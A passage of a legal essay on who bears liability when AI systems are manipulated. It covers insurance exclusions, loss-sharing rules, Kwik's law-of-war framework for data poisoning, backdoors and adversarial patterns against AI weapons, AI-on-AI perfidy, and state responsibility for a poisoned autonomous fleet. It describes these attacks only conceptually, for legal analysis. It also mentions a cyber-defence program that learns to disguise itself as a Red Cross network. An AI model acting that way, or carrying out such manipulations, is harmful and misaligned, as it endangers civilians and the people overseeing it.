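In policies other than compulsory motor insurance, insurers have more freedom to exclude losses. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Lloyd's introduced the rule while insurers were losing a dispute with Merck, an American drug company, over an older war exclusion. Merck had claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, malware that the United States attributed to Russia. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion did not apply to such an attack.

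An older clause, common in marine insurance, excludes losses from the use of a computer or software as a means of inflicting harm. This plainly covers malware. A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify, because the manipulator uses no computer or software of his own, although one could argue that he uses the vehicle's computer to inflict the harm.

Newer clauses exclude AI itself. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. These exclusions would probably apply to an invoice agent that runs on a language model, but not to a van's sign classifier, because it isn't generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for directors' and professional liability policies.

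The insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. If nobody knows who sent the email, this is difficult for a state-attack clause, but an AI exclusion doesn't depend on who the sender was. A deployer should therefore check its policy for AI exclusions before state-attack clauses. Section 2(6) prevents any of these clauses from reducing what the motor insurer owes the British cyclist.

### Dividing a loss of 1,000,000

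Suppose the cyclist's injuries are much worse and her loss is 1,000,000. Nobody finds the manipulator, and a court holds the maker 60% and the deployer 40% at fault.

Under joint liability, she can collect the full sum from either company, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. Under separate shares, each company owes her only its percentage. Under insurer-first payment, the deployer's motor insurer pays her the full sum and then recovers the maker's share from the maker. The example assumes the policy also covers the deployer's fault, so the insurer bears the deployer's 40%.

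Under separate shares, the result depends heavily on whether the court also assigns a percentage of the fault to the missing manipulator. If it assigns him half and divides the rest between the maker and the deployer in the same 60 to 40 ratio, the maker is 30% at fault and the deployer 20%.

| Rule | Both companies can pay | Maker insolvent | Deployer insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Victim gets 1,000,000: maker 600,000, deployer 400,000 | Victim gets 1,000,000, all from the deployer | Victim gets 1,000,000, all from the maker |
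| Separate shares, manipulator ignored | Victim gets 1,000,000: maker 600,000, deployer 400,000 | Victim gets 400,000 | Victim gets 600,000 |
| Separate shares, manipulator given half | Victim gets 500,000: maker 300,000, deployer 200,000 | Victim gets 200,000 | Victim gets 300,000 |
| Insurer first | Victim gets 1,000,000: maker 600,000, insurer 400,000 | Victim gets 1,000,000, all from the insurer | Victim gets 1,000,000: maker 600,000, insurer 400,000 |

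If a court assigns half the liability to a manipulator who cannot be found, and the operator and the maker each owe only their own share, the victim loses half her compensation even though both companies are solvent. The companies also have an incentive to attribute as much fault as possible to the manipulator, who is not in court to object. The European Union's Product Liability Directive prevents a maker from reducing the victim's compensation in this way.

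Under joint liability, a deployer that was 40% at fault must also pay the bankrupt maker's share of 600,000. This can seem harsh, but otherwise the loss would fall on the cyclist, who was not at fault at all. A deployer, unlike a passing cyclist, can also check a supplier's finances and insurance before buying its vans.

California mixes the two rules. Defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but owe only their own share for pain and suffering. If 700,000 of the loss is economic and the maker is insolvent, the deployer owes

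700,000 + 0.4 × 300,000 = 820,000

If the court assigns half the fault to the manipulator, the deployer's share falls to 20% and it owes 760,000. The deployer can use AB 316's exception for the fault of other people to reduce what it owes by 60,000, but not to avoid the medical costs.

If neither company was at fault and the van was not defective, the cyclist gets nothing under joint liability or separate shares, since only the manipulator, who has not been found, is liable. Under the British scheme she still gets 1,000,000. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would fill a similar gap for AI systems. The developer would have to pay, however careful it had been, if a system did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or was negligent.

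Such a rule helps only if the developer can pay, so Weil also wants developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance. He concedes that some risks are too large or too closely linked to insure. If one trigger made 500 vans crash on the same morning, each causing a loss of 1 million, their insurer would owe 500 million at once. For uninsurable risks, Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, scaled to the larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused.

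## When corrupting an enemy's system counts as an attack in war

If the 500 vehicles had been armed drones and an enemy army had activated the trigger, the victims could expect little from an insurer. Lawyers would first ask which side was attacking, because the attacker has most of the duties that protect civilians in war.

### Why it matters who is attacking

Jonathan Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, illustrates the problem with an invented massacre. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Alpha's enemy, Beta, prints turtle figurines with a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle. A vendor gives the figurines away at the market, and the guns kill dozens of people carrying them home.

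Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to check that its targets are military, take feasible precautions for civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If Beta was the attacker, it had to do all this before it gave away any turtles. If it was only taking a countermeasure against the guns, it had more general duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians. Kwik considers the main difference to be that Beta would not then have had to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage.

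Each side could plausibly blame the other, because Alpha never chose to shoot the villagers and Beta never fired a gun. Kwik fears that in such cases neither side will check the targets or estimate how many people are likely to die. He writes mainly for commanders who want to obey the law and need to know their duties beforehand.

### Violence through somebody else's weapon

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in ...". Altering a dataset or showing a system a deceptive object is not violent in itself. Cyber operations raise the same difficulty because they only send data, and most lawyers now judge them by their effects. According to CCDCOE, it is widely accepted that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage objects. Several states include indirect effects, such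 as the deaths of intensive-care patients after an operation cuts a hospital's electricity. A national position quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* also includes foreseeable deaths that result from disabling a military air traffic control system.

States disagree about whether an operation that stops a system from working without physically damaging it counts as an attack. Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage, while France, Germany and Japan also count a loss of function. Using poisoned data to make an air-defence system useless might therefore be an attack in France's view but not in Denmark's.

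CCDCOE argues that a state need only know that its operation will have violent effects, not wish to harm anyone, since otherwise it could escape the rules by claiming a better motive. But the violence must be directed against the adversary, which CCDCOE takes to include civilians under the other side's control. The villagers lived under Alpha's occupation, so on this reading Beta attacked them even if they were its own citizens. If Alpha's drones had shot the same people in a town that Beta held, Beta's trick would not have been an attack, although it could still have violated their right to life. Kwik's framework doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

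### Five ways to mislead a weapon

Kwik sorts manipulations by what the manipulator wants and how much the manipulator knows. The manipulator may want a weapon to detect a target where there is none (a false positive), miss a real one (a false negative), or lose accuracy in general, which Kwik calls a "random drop".

| Strategy | Example | Harm to the deployer's forces | Harm to civilians | Is it an attack? |
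|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | A poisoned drone fires on its own side's tanks | Wanted | Known, risked or unforeseen | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The turtles | Known, risked or unforeseen | Wanted | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Drones waste ammunition on tanks that do not exist | Known, risked or unforeseen | Known, risked or unforeseen | If he can reasonably foresee the harm |
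| False negative | Patches on uniforms hide soldiers | None expected | None expected | No, though a broader view is possible |
| Random drop | Poisoned data makes a weapon less accurate | Risked or unforeseen | Risked or unforeseen | If he can reasonably foresee the harm |

Turning an enemy weapon on its own side is usually a lawful aim, since enemy tanks are lawful targets. The manipulator must still consider who else might die. If he controls a backdoor, he should trigger it when few civilians are near. If he goes ahead despite expecting excessive civilian deaths, the attack is indiscriminate and may be a war crime.

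Deliberately turning a weapon on civilians is unlawful, but it can tempt a weaker army because public outrage may force a stronger enemy to withdraw good weapons, as Alpha did.

In an agnostic false positive, the manipulator only wants the weapon to fire at something other than his own troops. He may not care whether it hits a bus or a tree. Kwik considers this indifference legally irrelevant, because the manipulator can often foresee that some of the shots will hit people.

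Reducing a system's accuracy is harder to classify, because the manipulator seldom knows what mistakes will follow. Kwik's example is a system that protects convoys by automatically firing at ambushers. A manipulator who makes it less accurate only in towns can expect it to shoot some civilians, though he can't be certain.

Kwik normally treats hiding soldiers from a weapon as a countermeasure, because it makes the weapon fire less. Some lawyers define hostilities to include acts that seriously harm an enemy's military capacity, and on that view a very effective disguise might be an attack. The label would make little practical difference, because the disguise adds little danger to civilians. The label would matter more if the manipulator hid civilians from a weapon that counts them before it fires. The weapon would then fire when it should not, and by Kwik's test of foreseeable harm this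 could be an attack.

### The argument from foreseeable violence

Kwik's case for making the manipulator responsible can be set out in six steps:

1. Civilians lose their strongest protection if neither side takes on the attacking side's duties.
2. An act can be an attack because of its violent effects, even if the means are harmless in themselves.
3. Effects alone are too broad a test, because some violence is impossible to predict. The act should count only if the person intends violence or can reasonably expect it.
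4. Someone who makes a weapon fire at the wrong things can often expect violence, even if he doesn't care whom it hits.
5. Often even a careful deployer cannot detect the manipulation before the weapon fires.
6. The manipulator should therefore take on the attacking side's duties whenever he can reasonably foresee the violence.

The second and third steps have the most support, since many states and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of international law in cyberspace, apply the same test to cyber operations. The fifth step is true of a pattern that no human can see, but less true of crude poisoning that ordinary testing would expose. It also supports giving the manipulator duties more than it supports removing any from the deployer. Kwik largely accepts this and keeps many duties on the deployer.

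"Reasonably foresee" is vague, and Kwik acknowledges that lawyers have long argued about how certain a result must be. Proving what the manipulator foresaw is also hard, especially if he removes the pattern afterwards. Kwik suggests inferring it from the design. A backdoor gives so much control over the result that whoever triggered it almost certainly wanted what happened. But the deployer will usually hold the evidence, and it has an obvious interest in blaming its enemy.

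### Where Kwik goes beyond the *Oslo Manual*

If a manipulator foresees that the corrupted system will fire indiscriminately but doesn't want it to, the *Oslo Manual* places the attacking side's duties only on the deployer, while Kwik places them on the manipulator as well.

Suppose a commander wants an enemy drone swarm to waste its ammunition while his column escapes. He can make the drones detect nonexistent tanks, either at the edge of a village or in an empty field farther away. Under the *Oslo Manual* he must take constant care to spare the villagers, which would count against choosing the village. Under Kwik's framework he must also estimate how many villagers the drones would kill, use the field if feasible, and give up the plan if the deaths would be excessive compared with saving the column.

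Kwik's test also covers some cases of what Boothby calls a parry, since a defender may foresee where the deflected weapon will land. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby writes that he expects many cases between complete control and mere deflection to be difficult, and hopes that a new research project by Kwik will clarify them.

The framework is the proposal of one scholar, Jonathan Kwik, and no treaty deals specifically with these manipulations. Kwik is also helping to draft a manual on AI in warfare, a project due to run until 2027, according to his profile on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

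Kwik describes two kinds of system that are hard to fit into the framework. The first is a drone swarm with no central control, whose drones react to one another's messages. A manipulator can insert an intruder that sends false messages, but neither side may be able to predict how the swarm will behave. If nobody can foresee the violence, the manipulator doesn't become the attacker, however many people die. The second is a language model that advises an officer on targets. Someone who poisons its advice does not directly cause a strike, because the officer still decides whether to strike. The Lieber Institute article leaves open whether the answer should depend on how reasonable it was for her to follow the advice, and on whether the manipulator could foresee that she would.

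### A poisoned weapon that may be used next month

Suppose a manipulator poisons a weapon's training data so that the weapon becomes too confident in its identifications and fires more readily. The army plans to deploy it next month but could still change its mind. In Kwik's view, the harm is still too abstract for the poisoning to be an attack, because the manipulator can't sensibly weigh civilian deaths without knowing where, or even whether, the army will use the weapon. The manipulator may still have breached his duty of constant care.

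The delay alone can't be the reason. Someone who hides a bomb with a month-long timer in a barracks has attacked it, because nothing else has to happen for the bomb to explode. The poisoned weapon harms civilians only if its owner makes several further decisions. Say the manipulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the army will use it, a 30% chance that it will then do so near civilians, and a 20% chance that the poisoning will then cause it to shoot one of them. The chance of all three is

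0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3%

If he has seen orders to post the weapon at a market checkpoint, the first two uncertainties disappear and the chance rises to 20%. Kwik gives no numerical threshold, but by his reasoning the same poisoned data could be an attack in the second case and not in the first.

Backdoors qualify as attacks more readily than general poisoning does, because the manipulator chooses the trigger and the behaviour it causes, and often the timing. He may know as little as any other poisoner about the weapon's future use when he plants the backdoor. But by the time he presents the trigger, he can often see who is nearby and so can make the proportionality assessment that the law requires.

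If the poisoning was not an attack, the army becomes the attacker when it uses the weapon. It has that month to test the weapon before using it, which Kwik counts as another reason to leave the main duties with the deployer. Testing can reveal that a weapon fires too readily, but it will usually miss a backdoor.

### What the deployer still has to do

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to review whether using a new weapon would break international law. If the weapon uses a trained model, the review should check where the training data came from. Kwik reports that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for a drone project. He thinks a state that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data probably violates its duty. But if a skilled enemy hides a backdoor despite every reasonable safeguard, the state may still have reviewed the weapon properly and approved it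 in good faith.

Commanders may normally rely on the review, but they must watch for signs of compromise once the weapon is in use. Alpha's guns had a clean record, so their first shots at the villagers may not have been Alpha's fault. An officer who then saw the guns fire on a second group of shoppers would have had to switch them off, even though he didn't know about the turtles.

Boothby, cited by Kwik, holds that a deployer must do everything feasible to protect its weapons against known kinds of interference that could make them indiscriminate. The real turtle dates from 2017, so Alpha could hardly claim that such patterns were unknown. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Even if no reliable technical defence existed, Alpha could have kept the guns away from the market road or required a soldier to look at the camera picture before they fired.

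Under Article 51(8), an enemy's violations do not release an army from these duties to civilians. An army that learns that an enemy pattern is drawing its drones towards a school has to stop sending them there, and can't excuse the deaths by blaming the enemy. Kwik, however, holds deployers responsible only for manipulations they could foresee and identify. An army that releases badly poisoned weapons after missing obvious warnings may itself be making an indiscriminate attack.

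A careless deployer may still escape responsibility if an enemy's interference, rather than its own mistake, causes the harm. In the case of the wrongly aimed missile that State B's hackers diverted, CCDCOE finds some support for the view that State A broke no duty of precaution, because B's hack caused the deaths, not A's mistake. This seems too generous, since A's failure to check its target was just as dangerous at launch as it would have been without the hack.

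### Whether anyone can betray a machine

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37(2) permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. A soldier commits perfidy if he pretends to surrender and then shoots the enemy who comes to accept his surrender.

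Suppose soldiers wear sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The tank holds its fire, and they destroy it. If nobody was in or near the tank, the article's prohibition probably doesn't apply, because a tank cannot be killed or injured. If the soldiers go on to shoot the people the tank was guarding, whether the prohibition applies depends on whether they invited anyone's confidence.

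Price (2020), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, argues that only a human can be deceived in the sense that perfidy requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* discusses a similar case, in which malware kills an official by making his pacemaker malfunction. Most of its experts considered such a killing perfidious, but a minority held that confidence requires a human. In Price's version of the case, the pacemaker accepts the malware as an update from its civilian manufacturer. He sides with the minority because the article on perfidy speaks of leading an adversary "to believe", and computers have no beliefs. He adds that the American law on military commissions and the rules of the International Criminal Court both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

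Kwik also preferred this view in 2024, reasoning that a machine only executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the tank's report led a human operator to cancel a strike. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that deceiving an autonomous system could hardly be perfidy as the law is currently understood, though she noted a growing debate about changing it.

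Kwik and Velenczei took the opposite position in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a June 2026 Lieber Institute essay written with Samuel White of the National University of Singapore. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes and moves like a medical evacuation. An enemy surveillance system classifies it as medical, and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches drones that kill the defenders.

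The essay's definition of AI-to-AI perfidy has four conditions:

1. Someone simulates a sign of legal protection.
2. The deception is designed to exploit the enemy system's recognition software.
3. The system responds as the law requires, for instance by holding its fire.
4. The deceiver exploits this response to harm people.

The definition covers only deliberate deception by the people who design or operate the system. On this view, the machine relies on the sign in the functional sense that it holds its fire when it detects one, and it does not need to believe anything.

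White, Kwik and Velenczei defend this reading with what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army programs its weapons to spare ambulances, the more an enemy can gain by imitating one. If the law allowed this trick, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore the signs that mark ambulances, and people in real ambulances would die. This is a strong argument about what the rule should achieve, but the treaty still contains the word "believe". Even if states accepted the essay's reading, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would still have to find a person whose confidence the deceiver had invited.

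The prosecutor might argue that the commander who set the weapon to hold fire at medical vehicles trusted in advance that signs of medical status would be genuine, much as a general does when he gives his soldiers the same order. That argument suits the convoy, because it transmitted codes that real medical units use. It is weaker if the convoy transmits what sounds like random noise and the enemy's software happens to classify it as medical, because the commander never chose to trust that noise and the deceiver has exploited a flaw in her software. The Lieber Institute essay would still count this as perfidy if the deceiver designed the noise to be classified as medical.

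The pacemaker case probably falls outside the essay's definition because it doesn't meet the third condition. The pacemaker accepted the update, but not because the law of war required it to spare anyone. The functional reading is therefore narrower on this point than the view of the *Tallinn Manual* majority, so states may find it easier to accept. Price worries that a broad rule against deceiving computers would make ordinary cyber operations unworkable, since military software usually has to hide among civilian data.

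The soldiers in the sunglasses may also not know whether the tank doesn't fire because it has classified them as Red Cross staff, as civilians or as part of the background. Kwik distinguishes a manipulator who deliberately produces a protected label from one who only wants to avoid the label "soldier". It is much easier to prove that the first intended to abuse legal protection.

### False emblems and imaginary civilians

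A separate rule bans the improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems. According to the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, the rule applies whether the emblem deceives a human, a machine or nobody. Kwik and Wiese consider a cyber-defence program that learns by trial and error that enemies rarely attack Red Cross networks, and so disguises its own network as one. On their initial reading, the army using the program breaks the rule even if no one there foresaw the disguise.

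However, this rule requires an emblem or a recognised sign, and the sunglasses display neither. Price reports that the *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree whether sending an email from a false Red Cross address breaks the rule. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that uses certificates to prove that it is genuine, which would make it much harder to imitate. This would not make the label "civilian" harder to fake, because civilians have no emblem.

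A manipulator can also protect a military site by making the enemy's software detect people who aren't there. If an autonomous weapon detects dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot, it may cancel its strike because the expected deaths would be excessive. Using real civilians in this way is human shielding, which the law forbids. Kwik is initially inclined to see imaginary civilians as different, because nobody is put in danger. He compares the trick to spreading a false rumour that families live in empty rooms beside the depot, though he accepts that one can argue either way.

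The compliance paradox arises here too, because an army fooled by false civilians on a depot's roof may ignore real ones on the next roof. But the trick is probably a permitted ruse under current law, since protecting a depot does not in itself kill, injure or capture anyone. The deceived army must still treat people of doubtful status as civilians the next time its software detects them.

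## State responsibility when a corrupted weapon strikes a third country

Alpha's sentry guns killed villagers in a war that Alpha and Beta were already fighting, but a corrupted weapon can also hit a country that has no part in the dispute. Suppose State A keeps a fleet of uncrewed, armed underwater vehicles at sea, which launch missiles when their software detects an attack on A or an imminent threat of one. State B poisons the software's training data so that the vehicles will detect threats that do not exist. B knows that they may then fire at harmless objects, though it does not necessarily want this. Later, the vehicles classify a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers as a warship about to attack. The ship sails under the flag of State C, A's neighbour. The vehicles fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory.

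A is responsible only if the strike was its own act and breached an obligation. The main obligation here is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids states from using force against each other. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence against an armed attack, but C had not attacked anyone. Because A and C were at peace, A must also justify the strike on the naval centre, even though the centre would be a lawful target in a war.

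### Whether the strike was A's act

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, whatever a state's organs, including its armed forces, do in their official capacity counts as the state's own conduct. Article 7 extends this to acts that exceed their authority or defy instructions. If a sailor had fired at the cruise ship against orders, the attack would have counted as A's conduct. But no sailor chose the target, and the articles refer only to human conduct.

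Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, bases the state's responsibility on the commander's conduct. In her example, villagers fleeing an attack approach a military base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore its warnings. In one version, the base's defence system flags them as a threat, sentries wrongly confirm it, and the commander authorises fire. If he could have done nothing more to check, Pacholska thinks the army arguably broke no rule, because the ban on attacking civilians seems to require intent. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without any such check. The commander then acted wrongly by using the system at all, and his act is attributable to the state.

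Other lawyers require a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. Because an operator who has two seconds to press a stop button may have no real influence on the result, these lawyers look further back, to the officials who bought the system, set its limits or sent it out untested. Pacholska considers a causal link unnecessary, because the law of state responsibility only specifies whose conduct counts as the state's. Both approaches attribute the strike to A, since A's officials armed the vehicles and sent them to sea.

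The two sides differ more over future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation. Pacholska thinks it might be unfair to try a commander when such a weapon fails after passing its review. She proposes treating the weapon as an agent of the state, so that its acts count directly as the state's. The objection is that this implies machines are independent agents, which is hard to reconcile with efforts to keep people in control of them. Pacholska would use the label only for state responsibility and give the weapon no legal personality or moral standing.

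Her proposal would make it easy to attribute the strike on the cruise ship to A, but it would not establish that A broke the law, which may depend on how careful A was.

### How careful State A had to be

The UN Charter does not specify what happens when a state defends itself against an attack that never took place. On a strict reading of Article 51, self-defence is lawful only if there really was an armed attack, so A's precautions are irrelevant. States have not always read it that way. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be responsible for such a mistake, and Britain, France and several other states seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively concludes that the law may excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, at least in a split-second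 defensive reaction.

An underwater vehicle cannot hold an honest belief, so a court would have to apply this test to the people who built, tested and deployed it. A reasonable state would train the vehicles on enough good data and test them in realistic conditions, including encounters with other countries' unmanned vessels. It would protect the data and the finished model from intruders, and might add a mechanism that disables a vehicle after tampering. It would also carry out the legal review that a new weapon requires.

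A's responsibility depends partly on when B tampered with the system, because a review can't detect later tampering. If B poisoned the data before the review, A is probably responsible, provided that reasonable security would have kept B out and reasonable tests would have exposed the poisoning. If B broke in after the tests and altered the finished model, A has a better defence, as long as it had protected the model properly. The kind of poisoning also affects A's responsibility, since reasonable tests would probably miss a backdoor even if B had planted it years before the review.

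States could demand more than ordinary reasonableness. Under a standard of "abundance of caution", A would have to hire friendly hackers to attack the vehicles, pit them against a hostile AI system, and insist on very high confidence in their performance. One can argue that a reasonable state would do all this anyway. A fleet that never sleeps gives a good reason for insisting on it. If 50 vehicles each classify 200 vessels a day, and they mistake a harmless vessel for an attacker only once in a million classifications, the expected number of false attacks is

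50 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 per day

or about one every hundred days. Under the stricter standard, A would probably be responsible for the cruise ship unless its security was excellent and no reasonable state would have expected an enemy to have the skill to get in.

Strict liability would make A responsible however careful it had been. Some scholars have proposed this for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, but states have not adopted it. The argument for it is that A chose to send armed machines to sea, A holds nearly all the evidence about their training, and C could have done nothing to protect itself. States already accept a similar rule for satellites. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The argument against it is that a finding of unlawful force would label A an aggressor for something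 its enemy arranged, and might encourage C to shoot back. States could avoid that problem by making A pay for the damage without calling the strike a breach of the Charter.

### Force majeure and coercion

Article 23 excuses a state in cases of force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made it materially impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk.

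A would argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that B's sabotage was beyond its control. C would reply that a government that lets machines decide when to fire accepts the risk of tampering. Marques partly supports C, arguing that data poisoning is too well documented to count as an unforeseeable event and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain.

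Pacholska notes that the law usually treats a weapon's mechanical malfunction as force majeure, whereas a state may be responsible for a design failure that its review overlooked. Poisoned training data is closer to a design failure. The vehicles behaved as they had been trained to, and although an enemy had corrupted the data, A had accepted it. Even if A successfully pleads force majeure, it may still have to pay, because Article 27 leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must compensate for material loss.

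B's interference was not coercion under Article 18, although A might claim that it was. That article makes a state responsible for an otherwise wrongful act that it knowingly coerces another state to commit. Coercion means forcing a government to act against its will, and A's government did not know that anything was happening. B took some of A's weapons out of A's control without pressuring its government.

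### Whether State B used force

B fired no missiles, and few lawyers would call corrupting a dataset a use of force in itself. C's argument is stronger if B could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles, and in this example B knew that they might. Marques writes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its consequences, and seldom require proof that the state intended them.

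B would point out that its data harmed the ship only indirectly, through A's training program, tests and missiles. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats directness as one factor in whether a cyber operation is a use of force, but indirectness alone is no defence. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training rebels, who still had to decide whom to shoot. A's vehicles applied what they had learned from B's data, so no one chose to attack the ship after the poisoning.

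If B could not have foreseen a launch, perhaps because it expected the vehicles to fail their tests and stay in port, it probably did not use force against anyone. It may still have wronged A by breaking the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other may decide for itself, such as how to defend its coast. C would have little to claim from B, even though B's data led to the strike on C's ship.

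The state that used the weapon and the state that corrupted it can both be responsible for the same damage. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain's full claim of about £844,000, even though the minelayer remained unknown. By the same reasoning, the country that was struck could seek its whole loss from the state that used the weapon if that state had been careless, though it could not recover the same loss twice.

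### When hackers act for a state

B may have used private people rather than its own officials. Under Article 8, their acts count as B's if they acted on B's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts disagree about how much control this takes.

In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and had helped to choose their targets. The court still did not attribute the rebels' crimes against civilians to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

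In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in *Prosecutor v. Tadić*. For an organised armed group, it required only overall control. A state has overall control if it pays and equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military activities, even if it does not order each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the tribunal still looked for specific instructions. In 2007, in a case about the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility, but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international.

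Suppose B's defence ministry pays a group of hackers, gives them tools and tells them to make trouble for A's navy. The hackers decide on their own to poison the underwater vehicles. Under the effective control test, C would have to prove who did the poisoning and that the ministry directed or controlled that particular operation. Under the overall control test, the money and some joint planning might be enough, but only if the hackers were organised somewhat like an armed unit. The effective control test would normally apply in a dispute between states, so a ministry can protect itself by keeping its instructions vague.

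C can also argue that B is responsible without showing that B controlled the hackers. A state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. If B's police knew what the hackers were doing and could have stopped them, B may be responsible for its own failure to act.

### What State C may do, and what State A should show it

C's government will be under pressure to retaliate within hours. It may use force only if necessary to stop an attack or prevent an imminent one, and punishing A for a strike that is over does not qualify. If C believes that the vehicles malfunctioned and that A has switched them off, force is unnecessary. If the vehicles are still targeting C's ships and A cannot stop them, C has a strong case for destroying them, but a much weaker one for bombing A's ports.

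C can demand reparation and take the matter to the Security Council. It may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, used to press a responsible state to meet its obligations. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and C must normally ask A to comply first. If A turns out to have a valid excuse, C may itself have broken the law by taking them.

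A therefore needs to contact C immediately and admit that the missiles were its own. It should deactivate the fleet, retest the vehicles and give C evidence of what went wrong, such as the vehicles' logs, the poisoned examples, the dataset's history and the original test reports. A could also run the recorded sensor data through two versions of the vehicles' software, one trained with the poisoned examples and one trained without them.

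C has good reason to be sceptical, because any state that had fired on purpose could blame a hostile hacker. The burden should be on A to show that its mistake was reasonable. That may mean revealing how its weapons identify targets, which A will be reluctant to share with a neighbour whose navy it has just hit. A could instead let experts from a country that both trust examine the material.

### Stray drones in Finland and the Baltic states

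The closest real cases involve false or missing navigation signals, not poisoned training data. In 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea with long-range drones, and some ended up in countries not fighting in the war. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three incidents within about 48 hours in March. In one, a drone struck the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. In May a drone hit a fuel depot in Latvia (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026), and the Latvian government fell soon afterwards.

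The incidents continued into November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night and one of that night's warnings covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). By December, Estonia alone had counted 39 entries, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six of those drones had fallen on Estonian territory.

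These drones seem to have had only limited autonomy. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, listed human or technical errors in setting the routes among the possible causes, which suggests that people planned the routes and the drones followed them. Officials said that drones had lost their way, but did not claim that any had picked its own target.

Ukraine admitted that drones had strayed and apologised, but blamed Russia. Its foreign minister said an investigation had found that Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverted the drones that crashed in Latvia, according to Fakti's *Kiev apologizes to Latvia for two drones that crashed on its territory* (2026). After a NATO jet shot down another drone over Estonia on 19 May, Ukraine's foreign ministry again accused Russia of acting deliberately, invoked Ukraine's right to self-defence and denied that Ukraine had ever asked to use its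 neighbours' airspace, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA on drone incident in Estonia* (2026).

Estonia's military said the May incident happened during heavy Russian jamming and spoofing, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Hanno Pevkur, then the defence minister, also blamed Russian electronic warfare, but conceded in Channel 24's *Маємо свої плани* that Estonia did not know the cause for certain. In December, Herem also mentioned Russian interference, but had no confirmed explanation for a drone that had reached Estonia in November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Latvia's armed forces thought Russian electronic warfare had very likely caused a Ukrainian drone to enter the country from Belarus in August, according to Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026).

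Finland's investigation went the furthest. European Pravda's *У Фінляндії завершили розслідування щодо українських дронів на їхній території* (2026) reports that Finnish investigators traced four drones, all carrying explosives, to Ukraine. They concluded that GPS jamming from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad had diverted the drones on their way to Russia, and that wind might have contributed. They found no grounds for a criminal case.

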